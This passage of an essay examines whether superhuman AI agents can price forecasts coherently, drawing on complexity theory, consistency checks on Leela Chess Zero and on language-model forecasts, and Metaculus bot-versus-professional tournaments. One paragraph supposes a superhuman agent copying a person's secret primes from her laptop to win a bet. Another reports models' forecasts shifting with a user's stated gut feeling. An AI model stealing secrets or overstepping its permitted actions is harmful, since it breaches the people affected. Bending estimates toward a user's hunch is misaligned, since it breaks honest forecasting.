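If P ≠ NP, no feasible method can keep every large family of prices exactly coherent while making them reflect what the agent knows, so even a superhuman agent will probably contradict itself somewhere. But a weaker observer has to find the contradiction to profit from it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) ranks traders by the number of claims, k, that they can combine in one set of bets. For any fixed k, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a trader limited to k claims has a guaranteed profit.

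The power of n in that polynomial grows with k. Among 1,000 claims there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, which an agent could check quickly. There are also about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Checking those one by one would take more than 8,000 years at a trillion sets a second. (Better methods exist for many families of claims, but none is known that works for all of them.)

A human might still find a contradiction by luck, but if only a million of those sets of ten were contradictory, someone checking sets at random would need around 10¹⁷ attempts. If contradictions were common enough for a person to find one this way, the agent could also find some by briefly checking its own prices. It would then know that its prices were unreliable and could revise them.

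A weaker observer is unlikely to find a contradiction that the agent has missed unless she helped write the questions. In the factor bet, for instance, any price other than zero or one dollar contradicts arithmetic, and the woman can prove it by revealing the primes. Linked questions therefore mostly add places to hide a trapdoor, rather than giving weaker observers a reliable new way to beat the agent.

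### Do these limits make AI weak?

Some writers have argued that complexity theory severely limits what any AI could achieve. The essayist Gwern reconstructs their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*: most tasks that intelligent agents face are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small instances. The best agent would solve slightly larger instances than its rivals, gain slightly more, and have little more effect on the world in the long run. In one version, the writer Ramez Naam suggested that an AI twice as intelligent as its builders might only be able to design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

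Gwern rejects every step of this argument. The theorems usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Two agents that face the same theoretical limit can also differ enormously in speed, and the faster one can buy more computers.

Small advantages may also add up. Gwern uses chess ratings to calculate that the program Komodo would beat Magnus Carlsen in about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent".

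Gwern's argument seems right as a reply to the claim that AI will be weak. An agent could lose every bet about hidden prime factors and still be far better than people at science, business and war. But most of Gwern's examples are problems that nobody designed to be difficult, such as planning a delivery route. In a market, the other side may choose the question. If they have picked two primes to make their product hard to factor, the agent can't rely on facing an easy case, and an approximate factor is no use.

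Gwern suggests that an agent could get around this problem without factoring the number. In practice, the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Intelligence agencies have bugged computers before delivery, tapped cables and stolen keys. A superhuman agent that could act in the world might copy the primes from the woman's laptop. A theorem about factoring protects her only if the agent is limited to the published number or she is very good at keeping secrets.

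### Does anything depend on full efficiency?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the discussion on Arbital. He said he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on epistemic efficiency, and that people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. In his view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes fundamentally once a system becomes smarter in every way, and that threshold matters mainly for whether humans can still do anything useful. He added that assuming full efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and that his own work often assumes only something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

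A reply on the same page defends the concept as an answer to people who expect a very capable AI to follow a plan that they themselves can see is bad. But it concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

The factor bet supports Christiano's view. An agent that is efficient on everything except trapdoor questions would be almost as useful, and almost as dangerous, as a fully efficient one. For most purposes, it is enough to know that a person cannot see the flaw in a particular plan or forecast. Full efficiency matters more if someone wants to treat the agent's estimates as beyond challenge, for example by letting it price any contract a stranger proposes.

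### Contradictions in a superhuman chess program

Chess programs test how far superhuman ability rules out visible errors. According to Arbital, a modern program makes no mistakes that an ordinary person can understand as mistakes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports such mistakes in Leela Chess Zero, which is far stronger than any human player.

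Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues looked for pairs of positions that should have the same rating. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it. If there are no pawns and castling is not possible, turning the board around should not change the rating either.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
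|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but a beginner could recognize them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that reduced the chance to zero. A beginner who could bet on Leela's ratings could profit when it rated two identical positions differently, although she would lose any game against it.

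Some of these errors are unrelated to hard problems. A board without pawns has eight orientations, so a program could rate all eight and use the average. Its ratings would then be the same in every orientation, but it would have to do eight times as much work.

Errors after recommended moves are harder to remove. A program would play perfect chess if it recognized finished games, always recommended the move that led to the position it rated best, and never changed its rating after that move. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, generalized to boards of any size, takes exponential time in the worst case. Searching eight times as many positions before each rating reduced Leela's failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so more computation helps but doesn't remove all the contradictions.

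### Contradictions in language models' forecasts

Language models have made contradictory forecasts much more often. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues then tested eight models with ten kinds of check in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They treated the forecasts as prices from Hanson's market maker and calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee.

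A model failed a check if its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, was tested on questions from forecasting websites. It failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite and 56% of those that merely reworded a question.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve the forecasts with a program that put several related questions to a model and adjusted the answers until they were consistent. This made the model more consistent on the kind of check the program used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the checks.

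Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models to forecast a share's return on the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% for the two together. If each bet paid $1, someone who bought the first two at those prices and sold the third would gain 3.34 cents whatever the return was.

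The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more coherent than much newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for closer study because earlier tests suggested it was unusually coherent.

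Questions that linked two shares or several days made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, and some multiplied the guaranteed profit by about ten. In one of the most harmful, a user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

### Flaws of training and limits of computation

To answer all 14 questions coherently, a model only has to settle on four probabilities that add up to 100% and then add the right ones together, so these contradictions are not due to any hard problem. Random variation was not the main cause either, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same each time Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question. The model was able to answer coherently, since its contradictions almost disappeared when they asked all 14 questions in one session instead of separately.

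This may explain why a human forecaster, de Neufville (2026), reports more favourably in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. (He works with a company that makes such agents.) An agent that lists all the possible outcomes of one question can make its answers add up but still contradict itself when another user asks a related question the next day.

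Dragonevskiy argues that training causes some of the contradictions. Language models first learn by predicting text from many authors who disagree. Suppose half the authors assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it tend to write more formally. A formal style is then evidence that the writer asserts the claim, so a model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a 60% chance after a formal question and 40% after an informal one. A trader could buy a contract on the claim from the model at 40 cents, sell it back at 60 cents and keep the 20 cents whether or not the claim was true.

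A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove this gap, because the model is already predicting the text as well as possible. But the theorem only covers models trained to predict text, and companies train theirs further before releasing them. Dragonevskiy tried further training small models with a penalty whenever another program found a guaranteed profit. This reduced contradictions between claims and their opposites by a factor of about 100. In half of the runs, however, the model's answers became uninformative, and Dragonevskiy had to add a penalty for poor calibration to prevent this. The training did not make the models less likely to state falsehoods.

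A contradiction that comes from a limit of computation should remain after further training, even when the model sees all the questions at once and has plenty of time. It should also become harder to avoid as the number of linked questions grows. None of these tests of language models looked for such contradictions, which would be difficult to find by the same methods. To measure incoherence exactly, Andrews and Sarkar had to consider every possible outcome. With four ranges and four days, there are 256. With 50 days there would be more than 10³⁰, and the researchers could not complete the calculation either.

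### AI against professional forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters despite their contradictions. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots in several tournaments. A positive score means the bots did better.

| Tournament | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
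| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two results are not significantly different from a tie. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

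Bots that tie with the professionals are not necessarily efficient relative to them. Suppose a bot forecasts 50% and a professional forecasts 60%. If the professional can't predict the bot's errors, 50% is the best forecast even for someone who has seen both numbers. On such questions, the professional should score about two points worse on Metaculus's logarithmic scale. So if the two teams often disagree by this much, efficient bots would clearly win. The tournaments are too small to settle whether the bots are efficient, since the 95% confidence interval for the spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37.

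Other comparisons have led to similar disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the AI systems were not competing against people forecasting now.

ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026 had done worse on these questions than the price they were given. No forecaster with enough results to test had beaten the price by more than luck could explain. The 442 were not efficient even relative to someone who knew only the market price, because that person could have done better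 by repeating it.
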